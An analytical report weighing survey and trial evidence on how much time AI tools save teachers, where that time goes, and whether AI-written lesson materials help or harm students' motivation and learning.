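But some of the 49 minutes may come from the trial's design. EEF asked both groups not to look for new resources on Oak's website. This may have slowed down comparison teachers who normally relied on the site, while the Aila group could get similar material through the tool. Teachers also knew which group they were in. Diaries don't require teachers to remember a whole year, but they are still self-reports, and a teacher encouraged to use a time-saving tool may record 20 minutes when the work took 25.

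When Oak launched Aila, Booth reported in *Meet Aila, Oak Academy’s new AI assistant* that research with around 60 teachers had found a saving of about three and a half hours a week. That is more than four times the saving in the trial, and slightly more than the total time comparison teachers spent on preparation. The 60 teachers may have taught different age groups or had less material to start with, but their experience was clearly a poor guide to what a typical primary teacher would save.

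EEF's *Does guided use of Microsoft Copilot reduce the time teachers spend* describes another trial, due to start in February 2027 in colleges for students aged 16 to 19. Some departments will receive guidance on using Microsoft's AI assistant, and the others will plan as usual, with or without AI. The trial will therefore measure the value of the guidance more than that of AI itself.

### Ready-made plans in India

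A larger saving comes from Shiksha Copilot, an AI tool for government schools in the Indian state of Karnataka. *Shiksha Copilot* (Varuvel Dennison, 2025) reports that teachers' weekly lesson-planning time fell by an average of 2.02 hours. The researchers surveyed teachers before they received the tool and three months after its introduction, and 406 answered both times.

The average saving is fairly precise, with a margin of about ±0.4 hours, but individual results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 4.1 hours, twice the average. If the changes were normally distributed, about three in ten teachers would have saved no time or spent longer on planning than before.

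The study had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of the tool from other changes over those months, such as a lighter part of the school year. Almost 200 teachers completed the first survey but not the second, and they may have been less enthusiastic about the tool.

The tool also saved teachers work in a different way from a chatbot. A team of 23 curators checked and corrected AI-written lesson plans, then put them in a shared library. About three quarters of the teachers surveyed could choose plans from the library and edit them by hand, but could not ask the AI to write a new one. Much of the saving may come from the good library of lesson plans, which AI made easier to produce. The two hours exclude the curators' time, but that time is small per teacher if hundreds of teachers use the same plan.

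### Why the estimates differ

| Source | Who saved time | Work covered | Method | Saving per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | US teachers using AI weekly | Six tasks | Recall | 5.9 hours |
| Booth, on Oak's research | About 60 teachers | Lesson planning | Qualitative research | About 3.5 hours |
| Gallup, 2025 | US teachers using AI monthly | Six tasks | Recall | 2.9 hours |
| Varuvel Dennison, 2025 | 406 teachers in India | Lesson planning | Surveys before and after | 2 hours |
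| EEF, 2026 | Primary teachers encouraged to use Aila | All lesson preparation | Random assignment, diaries | 49 minutes |
| Roy and colleagues, 2024 | Science teachers asked to use ChatGPT | Preparation for Years 7 and 8 | Random assignment, diaries | 25 minutes |

The two randomised trials found the smallest savings, but they also measured the least work. The 25-minute saving was for about five hours of teaching. At the same rate, a teacher with 20 hours of lessons a week would save about 100 minutes a week. This is a rough estimate, because lessons for older pupils may contain more material that a chatbot gets wrong, or more essay questions that it can write quickly.

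Neither trial counted time saved on grading or administration. Three of Gallup's six tasks (making worksheets, making assessments and adapting materials) are close to what the trials called lesson preparation. If these tasks accounted for half of the 5.9 hours, Gallup's weekly users would have saved about three hours on preparation, still more than three times the saving in the Aila trial.

Much of the remaining difference probably comes from who used AI and how often. Gallup's weekly users had chosen their tools and kept using them, presumably because they found them helpful. The trials averaged results across all teachers assigned to use AI, including those who barely used it. The trial results are therefore a better guide for a district considering giving every teacher a tool, though a survey could better reflect the time regular users save if those users estimated it accurately.

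EEF found that teachers who used Aila more saved more time. But the researchers did not assign teachers at random to heavy or light use, so those who used it more may have had more lessons to write from scratch. Other teachers would not necessarily save as much time by using it as often.

Teachers may be able to save more time now than in these studies because AI models have improved. A current AI system can produce a full set of slides, a quiz and a letter to parents from one request, and is less likely to make mistakes that take time to correct. But many teachers in the Aila trial had little use for a new lesson plan, however good, because they already had one. Larger savings are more likely to come from work that teachers have to do from scratch each week, such as giving feedback on essays, but the trials did not measure that.

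The evidence supports a saving of about 30 to 90 minutes a week on lesson preparation for a teacher who is given an AI tool and some encouragement to use it. A teacher who chooses to use AI every week, for grading and paperwork as well as lesson preparation, might save one to three hours. The second range is less certain because it relies on surveys, but it is consistent with the NPR/Ipsos results and allows for the likely exaggeration in Gallup's. Some teachers may save six hours, but that is unlikely to be typical even among regular users.

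If weekly users saved one to three hours a week and less frequent users saved up to half an hour, the average American teacher in 2024-25 saved between about 20 minutes and just over an hour a week. The October 2026 result is compatible with that range, since most of the 64% who gained time said they had "somewhat more", which could easily mean an extra 49 minutes.

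## Where does the saved time go?

A teacher who saves time with AI might go home earlier, spend longer with students, or take on other work. People could call any of these "freed up time". Gallup's October 2026 question can detect time that moved into work the teacher values, which for many is work with students, but it can't detect a shorter working week.

Suppose a teacher works 50 hours a week and AI cuts two hours from her lesson preparation. Her principal notices that planning has become quicker and asks all staff for a weekly data report, which takes her an hour. She has one hour left. If she goes home earlier, her week falls to 49 hours, but she spends no more time with her students than before. If she spends the hour helping students after class, she still works 50 hours.

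The table shows how she could truthfully answer Gallup's question and a question about working hours, assuming students matter most to her.

| What happens to the two hours | Working week | Time for what matters most | Working hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home two hours earlier | 48 hours | No effect | Fewer |
| One hour of new duties, home one hour earlier | 49 hours | No effect | Fewer |
| Two hours with students | 50 hours | More | Same |
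| One hour of new duties, one hour with students | 50 hours | More | Same |
| Two hours of new duties | 50 hours | No effect | Same |

A teacher who saves two hours with AI and loses one of them to the report gives Gallup the same answers as a teacher who spends both on her students. Gallup's 64% is therefore compatible with schools taking back much of the time AI saved.

### Workload and hours in Britain

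YouGov's poll of British teachers for the trade show Bett asked about both workload and hours. It surveyed 1,033 teachers between 16 and 29 June 2026, according to Bett's *AI use reaches 80% among teachers in the United Kingdom* (2026). Kenney gives these figures for teachers who used AI:

| Effect of AI | Workload | Working hours |
|---|---|---|
| Less | 51% | 35% |
| Same | 40% | 55% |
| More | 9% | 4% |

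The answers about hours add up to 94%, and the other 6% presumably didn't know. About 80% of the teachers used AI, so roughly 28% of all teachers in the poll said it had shortened their hours (0.80 × 0.35). YouGov's 80% seems to exclude teachers who had tried AI only once or twice, whereas Gallup counted such people as users, so the British users should be somewhat keener on AI than Gallup's.

The published accounts paraphrase the question about hours differently. In Kenney's version, 35% worked fewer hours "by using AI for specific teaching tasks", while Bett's *The state of AI in education 2026* (2026) describes them as "working fewer hours". A teacher who spends less time on worksheets and more on meetings could say yes to the first version and no to the second. If YouGov's wording was closer to Kenney's, fewer than 35% may have had a shorter week.

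Press reports also disagree about the basic result. Government Technology's headline, *Third of teachers say AI has not reduced their hours*, reverses the finding, but the article correctly reports that a third work fewer hours.

Duncan Verry, who runs Bett's events, explained the gap between workload and hours by saying, "The time comes back and something else fills it." That is a reasonable guess, but YouGov didn't ask where the time went, as Illingworth points out. The 55% whose hours stayed the same include teachers who saved no time. If everyone who worked fewer hours also reported a lighter workload, only 16% of users had a lighter workload without shorter hours (51 − 35). More users than that could have put their saved time into other work, since a teacher with new duties may say her workload is unchanged, but the poll doesn't show that most did.

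Bett makes money by bringing schools and technology companies together, and it produced the report with Lenovo, which sells computers. Both would have gained more from a finding that AI shortens teachers' working hours, so the disappointing result on hours is fairly credible. Verry's conclusion suits Bett's business better. He said teachers had taken AI "about as far as they can on their ..." and the next steps depended on other people's decisions. School leaders who make such decisions are the customers that Bett's exhibitors want to meet.

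Senior leaders also made up 429 of the 1,033 respondents, a much larger share than they make up of school staff. YouGov weighted the results to represent UK teachers, which should reduce the problem. The imbalance could still affect answers about hours, because leaders have more control over their own time and assign many of the duties that might fill a classroom teacher's time.

The share of teachers whose workload rose has grown. In Bett's 2025 poll, 34% reported a lighter workload and 3% a heavier one, according to Government Technology's *Over 40 per cent of teachers feel like 'cheats' using AI*. It is unclear whether those percentages describe all teachers or only users. Even if they describe all teachers, both shares rose, because the 2026 equivalents are about 41% and 7%. One possible reason is that AI reached more reluctant teachers. Weekly use doubled from 26% to 52% over the year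 by Bett's count. (Illingworth writes that use as a whole doubled to 80%, but the doubling was in weekly use.)

The share of teachers who expected to use AI more in the coming year fell from 68% to 47% over the same period. Disappointment about the hours saved could have contributed, but so could the fact that people who already use a tool every week have less room to use it more.

### Why 35% and 64% can both be true

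The two polls measured different outcomes. A teacher who spends her saved hours with students would be counted in Gallup's 64% but not in Bett's 35%. If she goes home early instead, she would be counted in Bett's figure but might not be in Gallup's.

If American users' hours had changed as British users' did, at least 29% of the American users (64 − 35) would have gained time for what matters most without working less. This is only an illustration, because the countries differ in contracts, school calendars and tools, but it shows that many teachers could have benefited in Gallup's sense while working the same hours.

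A teacher's workload can also feel lighter without her hours falling. Suppose two teachers both work 50 hours, but one spends the last three on Sunday night finishing slides for Monday, while the other uses AI to have her slides ready by Thursday and marks essays at her own pace. The second could fairly say that AI eased her workload. This matters in England, where the Department for Education will judge a £23 million trial of classroom technology partly on its effect on workload. On Bett's figures, AI helped about half of its users when measured by how heavy the work feels, and about a third when measured by hours.

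### What Korean workers did with the time

Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, looked more closely at what happens to saved time, but among workers in general. They work at the Bank of Korea, South Korea's central bank, which paid for the study. In May and June 2025, they surveyed 5,512 employed people aged 15 to 64 in South Korea through an online panel and weighted the answers to match the workforce by occupation, age and gender.

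Respondents first gave their total weekly hours and then the hours they worked, excluding breaks and idle time. Suh and Oh call the difference "on-the-job leisure". Next, respondents chose their main tasks from a list for their occupation and estimated how much generative AI had changed the time each one took. Finally, they estimated their output on a scale where 100 was their output before they used AI.

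About 37% had used generative AI for work in the previous week. Among these users, working time fell by an average of 3.8%, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. About half of the users saved almost nothing, while some reported savings of more than 20%. Workers who saved more time didn't report producing more. The correlation between time saved and reported output was 0.008, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match.

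The share of time at work that users spent on leisure rose by 1.3 percentage points. Suh and Oh conclude that workers took the gains primarily as leisure, but its role seems smaller based on their averages. For someone who spends 40 hours a week at work, 36 of them actively working, a 3.8% saving on the active hours is 82 minutes, while 1.3% of the 40 hours is 31 minutes. Leisure during the working day would then account for well under half of the saving, and the rest would have gone into a shorter week or other tasks.

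The near-zero correlation is also weaker evidence than it looks. People find it hard to put a number on their output, and random errors in their answers pull a correlation towards zero even when a real relationship exists. More than a third of users said their output had fallen since they started using AI, which may reflect trouble learning the tools or trouble answering the question. Some of the time figures are also hard to reconcile, because the average saving was 3.8% for all users but only about 2.8% for professionals, the major occupational group with the highest average. Suh and Oh may have calculated the two figures differently.

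Even so, the results for education fit what teachers report elsewhere. Developing educational materials was among the tasks with the largest time savings, at 9.8%, compared with an average of 1.9% across 156 tasks. For education professionals, a single task typically accounted for 61% of the time they saved. That figure is rough because it is based on only 64 of them, but it suggests that AI helps teachers a lot with one or two tasks and very little with the rest.

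The finding about leisure applies less well to teachers. An office worker who finishes a report early can take a longer coffee break, but a teacher can't take a break while teaching, because the timetable fixes her class hours and someone has to be in the room. She saves time in free periods, in the evening and at weekends. Some of that time may make her free periods calmer, but time saved on a Sunday is leisure at home and shortens her working week.

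Output also means something different in schools. A teacher who saves two hours may write fuller comments or prepare a better discussion, but she won't teach two more lessons, so a question about the volume of her work could easily miss these improvements. There is always another pupil who would benefit from attention, so teachers are probably more likely than office workers to put saved time back into the job, with or without pressure from a principal.

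The Korean workers who saved more time reported a larger rise in job satisfaction, even when their output was the same. The effect was small, and an average time saving of 3.8% went with a rise of about 0.15 points on a scale from −5 to 5.

### Who keeps the saved time

Utecht argues that schools tend to fill any time staff save with a new initiative, another data meeting or one more form. If teachers save an hour a week and the school gives them an hour of new tasks, he writes, nobody has gained anything. He considers this a leadership problem and wants principals to protect the time.

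Illingworth makes a similar argument using a 1955 essay in *The Economist*, in which the naval historian C. Northcote Parkinson wrote that work expands to fill the time available for it. Parkinson pointed to the British Admiralty, where the number of officials rose from 2,000 to 3,569 between 1914 and 1928 while the number of large warships in service fell from 62 to 20. Illingworth acknowledges that the essay was satire. It also describes hiring more officials, so it doesn't show that employers give extra duties to staff who finish early.

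Extra work can fill the time AI saves even when no one asks for it. Illingworth gives an invented example of someone who saves 210 minutes over a fortnight. A new report that a manager requested takes 90 of those minutes, but another 65 go into a weekly update that has grown from three lines to ten without anyone asking. This can easily happen in schools. Once a history teacher can produce a reading passage at three levels in half an hour, her colleagues may start doing the same for every lesson, and parents may come to expect it. The pupils benefit, but the teacher's preparation time returns to where it was.

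Contracts limit some of this. In England and Wales, a head can require a full-time teacher to be available for at most 1,265 hours a year, known as directed time. Illingworth argues that these hours won't fall just because a worksheet takes less time to make. That is true, but directed time covers only about 32 hours a week over a 39-week school year. A teacher who works 50 hours a week does the other 18 outside directed time, and AI could reduce those. The cap also protects teachers to some extent, because a head who wants another weekly meeting has to fit it into the 1,265 hours.

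Others would reply that the length of the week is the wrong measure of AI's benefit. If a teacher spends an hour less on paperwork and an hour more with students, both she and the students benefit, even though her workday is no shorter. Educators' answers to Gallup support this, since they overwhelmingly find helping a student more meaningful than completing forms. Utecht agrees and says he would always make that trade.

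Gallup's 2025 report lists more nuanced feedback, individualised lessons and emails to parents among the things teachers do with saved time, along with getting home to their families earlier. Illingworth objects that three of these four are more work, though he concedes that it may be better work.

His objection is strongest where the aim is to keep exhausted people in the profession. About three in ten teachers and school leaders in England are considering leaving within a year (Chantler-Hicks, 2026, *Teacher and leader workload rates remain high*). Better feedback on essays helps pupils, but a teacher who already works every Sunday may still leave. Pupils, though, benefit more from an hour of extra help than from an hour their teacher spends at home, at least in the short term.

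It also matters who chooses the new work. A teacher gains control over her time if she decides to spend her spare hour with a struggling reader, but not if her principal assigns her to a reading group, even if the pupils get the same help. In either case, she might tell Gallup that she had more time for what matters most.

New duties can leave some teachers worse off than before AI. The principal in the earlier example asked all staff for the weekly report, so those who don't use AI saved nothing and now work an hour more. If 59% of the staff saved two hours each and everyone took on one hour of new duties, the average gain would be only 11 minutes (0.59 × 2 − 1 = 0.18 hours). Gallup asked only users about time, so the non-users' loss would not appear in its results.

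Users can also lose time, because a duty recurs every week while the time saved varies. Suppose the teacher saves two hours a week in the ten weeks when she starts a new topic, but only half an hour a week in the other 27. She then saves an average of 54 minutes a week, less than the hour she spends on the report.

### Have teachers' hours fallen?

If AI were substantially shortening the working week, official figures on hours should eventually show it. The Department for Education surveys more than 10,000 teachers and leaders in England each year. In the 2026 results, which Chantler-Hicks reported in November, full-time teachers worked around 50 hours a week and leaders more than 56. The National Education Union's *Working lives of teachers and leaders report shows staff overwhelmed by workload* gives almost identical figures for 2025. Hours therefore barely changed while weekly AI use among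 British teachers doubled.

That fits the view that other work fills the saved time, but it is weak evidence. Weekly use rose by 26 percentage points, so even if every new weekly user had worked one hour less per week, the average for all teachers would have fallen by only about 16 minutes, too little to notice in figures rounded to the nearest hour.

An earlier fall in hours is equally weak evidence of AI's effect. Workplace Journal's *Teacher workload hits four-year low as many still consider leaving, report reveals* (2025) reports that teachers' average week fell from 48.1 hours to 46.9 in 2025. These averages are below 50, probably because they include part-time staff. At the time, 26% of teachers used AI weekly, and each of them would have had to work about 4.6 hours less for AI to explain the whole fall. The randomised trial of the lesson-planning assistant Aila found a saving of 49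 minutes, so most of the fall almost certainly had other causes.

American figures would be just as hard to interpret. Gallup put the average American teacher's week at 50 hours in 2025, and an average saving of 20 minutes to an hour is at most about 2% of that. A change in class sizes or staffing could easily hide it. Researchers would learn more from a randomised trial in which teachers kept a diary of their whole working week, including meetings, paperwork and time with students. They could then see whether time saved on lesson preparation went to other work or shortened the week.

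## Is the teaching better or worse when the teacher uses AI?

Most teachers who use AI believe it improves their work. But in a 2025 trial in Turkey, students whose teachers received an AI tool found their classes less interesting, and students of weaker teachers also did worse on exams. AI has had better results in trials where it supported tutors while they worked with students.

### How teachers rate the quality

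In Gallup's 2025 survey, 64% of teachers who used AI to adapt materials said it improved the quality of that work, as did 57% of those who used it for grading and feedback. For each task, no more than 16% said it lowered quality.

| Task | Higher quality | No meaningful change | Lower quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative work | 74% | 22% | 4% |
| Supplementing instruction | 65% | 26% | 9% |
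| Adapting materials | 64% | 25% | 11% |
| Analysing student data | 61% | 32% | 7% |
| One-on-one instruction | 61% | 29% | 10% |
| Making worksheets | 60% | 27% | 13% |
| Making assessments | 58% | 30% | 12% |
| Preparing lessons | 58% | 31% | 11% |
| Grading and feedback | 57% | 27% | 16% |

The last column is 100 minus the other two, so rounding could shift it by a point. Each row covers only teachers who used AI for that task. Since 16% of teachers graded with AI at least monthly, the 57% for grading is about 9% of all teachers.

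These ratings are weak evidence of better teaching, partly because they come mostly from satisfied users. A teacher who tried AI grading, disliked the comments and soon gave up probably isn't in the table. Among teachers who adapted materials with AI, 15% of weekly users reported "much higher" quality, compared with 3% of monthly users. Practice may lead to better materials, but teachers also use AI more often when they like the results.

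Teachers can also mistake polished AI output for good material. Alp Sungu, who led the Turkish trial, says in FutureEd's article that when he uses AI for his own courses, the output "just looks great" at first, but he then finds examples and numbers that make no sense.

Teachers who did not choose to use AI were less impressed. Edtech Insiders' *How AI Is Changing Teaching Workflows* reports that in the 2024 ChatGPT trial in England, 26% of teachers rated their lesson materials as slightly better and 22% as slightly worse. The rest saw little difference. ChatGPT was weaker then, which may explain some of the gap between these ratings and Gallup's.

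Self-ratings can still reflect real improvements. A teacher with no time to simplify an article might once have given her English learners the original. If AI lets her give them a version they can read, she is right to say her materials have improved.

Better materials don't necessarily make someone a better teacher. In the NPR/Ipsos poll, 72% of teachers who used AI said it had improved their materials, most of them only "a little". They couldn't answer that it had made their materials worse. Only 32% of all teachers agreed that AI was making them a better teacher, while 52% disagreed. Since 62% of teachers used AI, at most about half of users could have agreed (0.32 / 0.62 = 0.52).

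### The trial in Turkey

Barshay described one of the first randomised trials of AI in real classrooms in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*, a July 2026 article in the nonprofit education news outlet The Hechinger Report. *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, a draft paper by Sungu, Lira and Duckworth released that June, reports the trial. It ran for ten weeks in spring 2025 with 193 teachers and 2,816 students at 14 schools in a chain of private middle and high schools in Turkey.

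In *The Classroom AI Reality Check*, the researchers randomly assigned 85 subject departments to three groups. They assigned whole departments because teachers in a department often share materials. Some departments taught as usual, some received an AI tool, and some received the tool along with emails encouraging them to use it. The tool ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, drew on materials from Turkey's national curriculum, and had ready-made settings for tasks such as planning lessons, writing exams and giving feedback. Teachers who received it had an hour of training.

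Teachers mainly used the tool to produce materials such as lecture notes, homework and exams, which were the subject of about 66% of their conversations with it. Another 16% were about instructional support, such as correcting misconceptions or adapting work for different students. The median conversation contained only two requests, which suggests that many teachers accepted the AI's first or second answer, although the logs would not record any changes they made later in a word processor.

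The effects on students, in standard deviations (SD), were:

| Outcome | All students | Students of lower-performing teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic motivation | −0.11 SD | Not reported separately |
| Exam results | No significant change | −0.13 SD |
| Confidence | Lower, but less certain | −0.18 SD |

The figures for lower-performing teachers come from *Efficient ≠ Good*, a commentary on the paper. The researchers measured intrinsic motivation, which means wanting to learn something for its own sake, by asking students how enjoyable, interesting and important they found each course. On a five-point scale with a standard deviation (SD) of one point, a fall of 0.11 SD would result if one student in nine gave a rating one point lower. A drop of 0.13 SD in exam score would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 45th percentile.

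### How certain are the effects?

The paper's abstract gives no margins of error, but if a result is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, its 95% range excludes zero, so the margin must be smaller than the effect itself. On that assumption, the true fall in motivation could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 0.22 SD, and the exam loss among students of lower-performing teachers could be as large as 0.26 SD. The ranges are probably fairly wide, because students in the same department share teachers and materials. As a result, 2,816 students in 85 departments provide much less information about the tool's effect than 2,816 students assigned individually.

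The researchers did not measure motivation or confidence before the trial. Random assignment makes a large initial difference between the groups unlikely, but measuring both at the start would have made the results more precise.

Many students scored near the top of the exams, so the exams could have missed both gains and losses in learning. The flat average therefore doesn't prove that AI had no effect. The high scores may also be one reason a loss appeared only among students of lower-performing teachers, since those students were less likely to score near the maximum. But those students also lost confidence, which the limits of the exams can't explain.

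The researchers called teachers "lower-performing" if their classes had done worse than their department colleagues' classes before the trial. A good teacher who took on the most difficult classes could therefore count as lower-performing, and the loss may have had more to do with struggling students than with weak teaching. Results for one group are also less reliable than results for everyone, because comparing several groups on several outcomes makes a chance difference more likely.

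### Why might students lose interest?

Sungu told Barshay he suspects that teachers who rely on AI-generated material lose their "personal voice". A history teacher who grew up on a farm might explain soil erosion with a story about her father's fields, but a chatbot won't include that story unless she supplies it. If several teachers use the same tool, their lessons may also become more alike.

Pedro (2026), in *AI Can Make Teachers More Productive. But What About The Students?*, finds the researchers' other explanation more relevant, that teachers may think less about a lesson when AI writes it. A teacher who writes her own worksheet has to decide which example comes first and anticipate where the class is likely to get confused. If she skips that work, she may be less prepared for students' questions, even if the worksheet is fine. She also gets less practice at planning, so the harm could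 grow over several years, and a ten-week trial would not show that.

Both explanations are guesses, because the researchers did not observe lessons or analyse the materials. Trust and Maloy's *AI-generated lesson plans fall short on inspiring students and promoting critical thinking* gives them some support. It found that civics plans from common chatbots did not offer more engaging or effective learning than existing methods. But this finding is about the plans themselves, and a good teacher could improve a dull plan before using it.

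Students' motivation fell more if their teachers had used AI heavily before the trial. This is surprising, since a new AI tool should have changed those teachers' habits least, unless they used it for many more lessons. During the trial, the same teachers became more pessimistic about AI's effect on learning, while those who had used it less became more optimistic. Sungu and colleagues suggest that people are impressed at first by how quickly AI responds and notice its drawbacks later. If so, new users' high ratings of AI may not last.

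The researchers also describe a principal-agent problem, in which one person acts on behalf of others but doesn't bear all the consequences. Here, the teacher gains a free hour while the students sit through a duller lesson. Surveying only teachers, as Gallup did in October 2026, would show the time they save but could miss the effect on students.

### Would the same happen in American schools?

American teachers use AI much as the Turkish teachers did, mostly to prepare lessons and materials, and many have had only one training session. The finding that weaker teachers' students lost the most is also relevant to the United States because early-career teachers were among the heaviest users in Gallup's 2025 survey. New teachers are not necessarily weak, but they have had less practice at spotting a bad explanation.

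But the Turkish schools were private, followed a national curriculum and had students with high marks. The trial included no elementary schools. It also tested only one tool, built on a model that is now well behind the best ones. A newer model would make fewer mistakes but wouldn't necessarily produce more personal lessons.

Teachers in the comparison group could use any other AI they liked. Sungu says the trial may therefore understate the risks of relying heavily on AI-generated materials. That is true if the harm comes from AI-written materials in general. But if it came from something particular to this tool, such as the shared collection of curriculum materials it drew on, the trial could overstate the harm from a chatbot that teachers choose for themselves.

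A tool made for schools is not an obvious solution. Pearson and Jensen, who surveyed almost 3,400 teachers in New South Wales, argue in *The Classroom AI Reality Check* that AI adds value to teaching only when it is purpose-built for education, designed with experts and rigorously tested. But the Turkish tool was built for teachers around the curriculum, and motivation still fell.

The trial is good evidence that a benefit to teachers doesn't automatically reach students. It is much weaker evidence of the size of the effect in American public schools, where a similar trial could well find a smaller effect or none.

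### Trials with better results

In a 2024 trial by Stanford University researchers, students were four percentage points more likely to master a lesson's topic if their tutors had Tutor CoPilot, an AI tool that suggests what a tutor might write next. The trial included about 900 tutors and 1,800 American school students, and the tutors taught mathematics through online chat. The tool might suggest, for example, a guiding question for a student who had added the denominators of two fractions. The gain was largest, at nine points, among students of lower-rated tutors, the group in which the Turkish trial found the most harm from AI.

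*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a smaller trial, with 165 students in five British secondary schools. LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching, drafted messages to students during maths tutoring, and human tutors could edit them before sending. The tutors sent about three quarters of the drafts with almost no changes. Students tutored this way solved 66% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 61% for students who had human tutors alone. The researchers call the trial exploratory and recommend following students for several months and using standardised tests. Google has an interest in a good result for its own model.

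AI can also give feedback to teachers. In Utah, researchers tested software that analysed recordings of lessons and told teachers how often they asked students to explain their thinking. Among the more than 200 mathematics and science teachers in the study, those who received the feedback asked about 20% more of these questions. The feedback had no clear effect on other teaching practices, and asking more of these questions doesn't guarantee that students learn more.

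*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) also reports a learning gain from AI that instructors had designed, but university students are older and work more independently than schoolchildren.

These results may differ from the Turkish ones because the AI took over a different part of teaching. The Turkish teachers mostly used it to produce materials, so it could replace their thinking about a lesson. Tutor CoPilot gave tutors advice during a conversation. They still had to decide whether the advice suited the student, and they could see at once whether it worked.

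The trials also measured different things, so they are hard to compare. Tutor CoPilot improved students' mastery of a single lesson's topic, which is easier to raise than an exam result after ten weeks. Tutors are often less experienced than classroom teachers, so they may benefit more from suggestions.

### What teachers fear and hope

Teachers' biggest worries are about students using AI, which the Turkish trial did not test. In the NPR/Ipsos poll, 54% said the statement that AI makes it harder for students to learn critical thinking described their views very or extremely well, and another 18% said somewhat well. 55% saw AI as mostly a shortcut that students use to avoid work. Only 3% strongly endorsed the idea that it helps students who are behind catch up.

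Students' use of AI can still make teaching harder. In the same poll, 57% of teachers said AI made it harder to assess what students know, and 59% said it was eroding trust between students and teachers. About 39% now require more assignments to be done by hand, and the same share require more work in class. Michele Naber, a biology teacher in California, told Michigan Public that she had stopped giving extra credit for beach cleanups because students could fake the photographs. Many of the students who lost that chance for credit had probably never faked anything.

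40% of teachers thought AI had a negative effect on education, 9% a positive one and 49% a mixture. Among high school teachers, 47% thought the effect was negative, compared with 32% of elementary teachers, according to Ipsos' *Teachers concerned about the impact of AI on students’ critical thinking* (2026). High school teachers are also among the heaviest users of AI. This is not a contradiction, because a teacher may like using AI to write quizzes but worry about students using it to write essays.

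Teachers mostly hope AI will improve access and feedback. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 57% of teachers, and 65% of special education teachers, expected AI to make learning materials more accessible for students with disabilities. Half of all teachers surveyed expected better real-time feedback for students, and 46% expected more engaging materials. Only 33% thought AI would help them teach in a way that encouraged deeper thinking. The Turkish students' ratings give some reason to doubt that materials will be more engaging, at least when AI writes them and teachers change little.

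Education Week's surveys show a similar split. *Is AI Good for Students?* (Prothero, 2025) found that educators had mixed feelings about AI even as they used it more. They saw that chatbots eased some of their work, but also that students could use them to avoid learning. More than a year later, *Teachers Debate AI in Classrooms* (Langreo and Solis, 2026) found educators still divided over AI's role in education.

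### Which uses does the evidence favour?

The case for AI is strongest for routine paperwork. Teachers rated its effect on quality highest for this work, and a bland letter about a field trip is unlikely to affect students' learning. No trial has shown that students benefit when AI does the paperwork, but the risk is low. The main exceptions are documents that directly affect a student's education, such as a special education plan.

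Using AI for first drafts also looks reasonable if the teacher knows the subject and checks them. The English trials found no loss of quality in lesson materials, and the Turkish researchers found no reliable harm to exam results among students of stronger teachers. Sungu suspects that those teachers treat AI's output as a draft and revise it. *The Hidden Cost of AI in Schools* (2025) describes interviews with 57 secondary school teachers in Sweden and Australia who rewrote or rejected much of what AI produced. But nobody has shown that checking is what protects students. To find out, researchers could give every teacher the same tool and randomly assign half of them to revise everything it produces.

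Some drafts are also much easier to check than others. Naber says AI cut the time she takes to write multiple-choice questions from about an hour to five minutes. An experienced biology teacher can quickly see whether such a question has one right answer. A new teacher who asks for a whole unit on genetics has far more to check and less knowledge to draw on.

The Turkish trial casts the most doubt on using AI-written lessons and materials with few changes, especially with students who are already struggling. A principal who wants to help new teachers might do better with AI that gives them advice, as Tutor CoPilot did for tutors, than with AI that writes full lessons for them.

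There is too little evidence to recommend using AI for grading. Teachers reported lower quality more often for grading than for any other task, and none of these trials tested AI grading on its own. Reading students' work also shows teachers what their classes have misunderstood. A history teacher who uses AI to mark thirty essays may never learn that half the class thinks drought alone caused the Dust Bowl.
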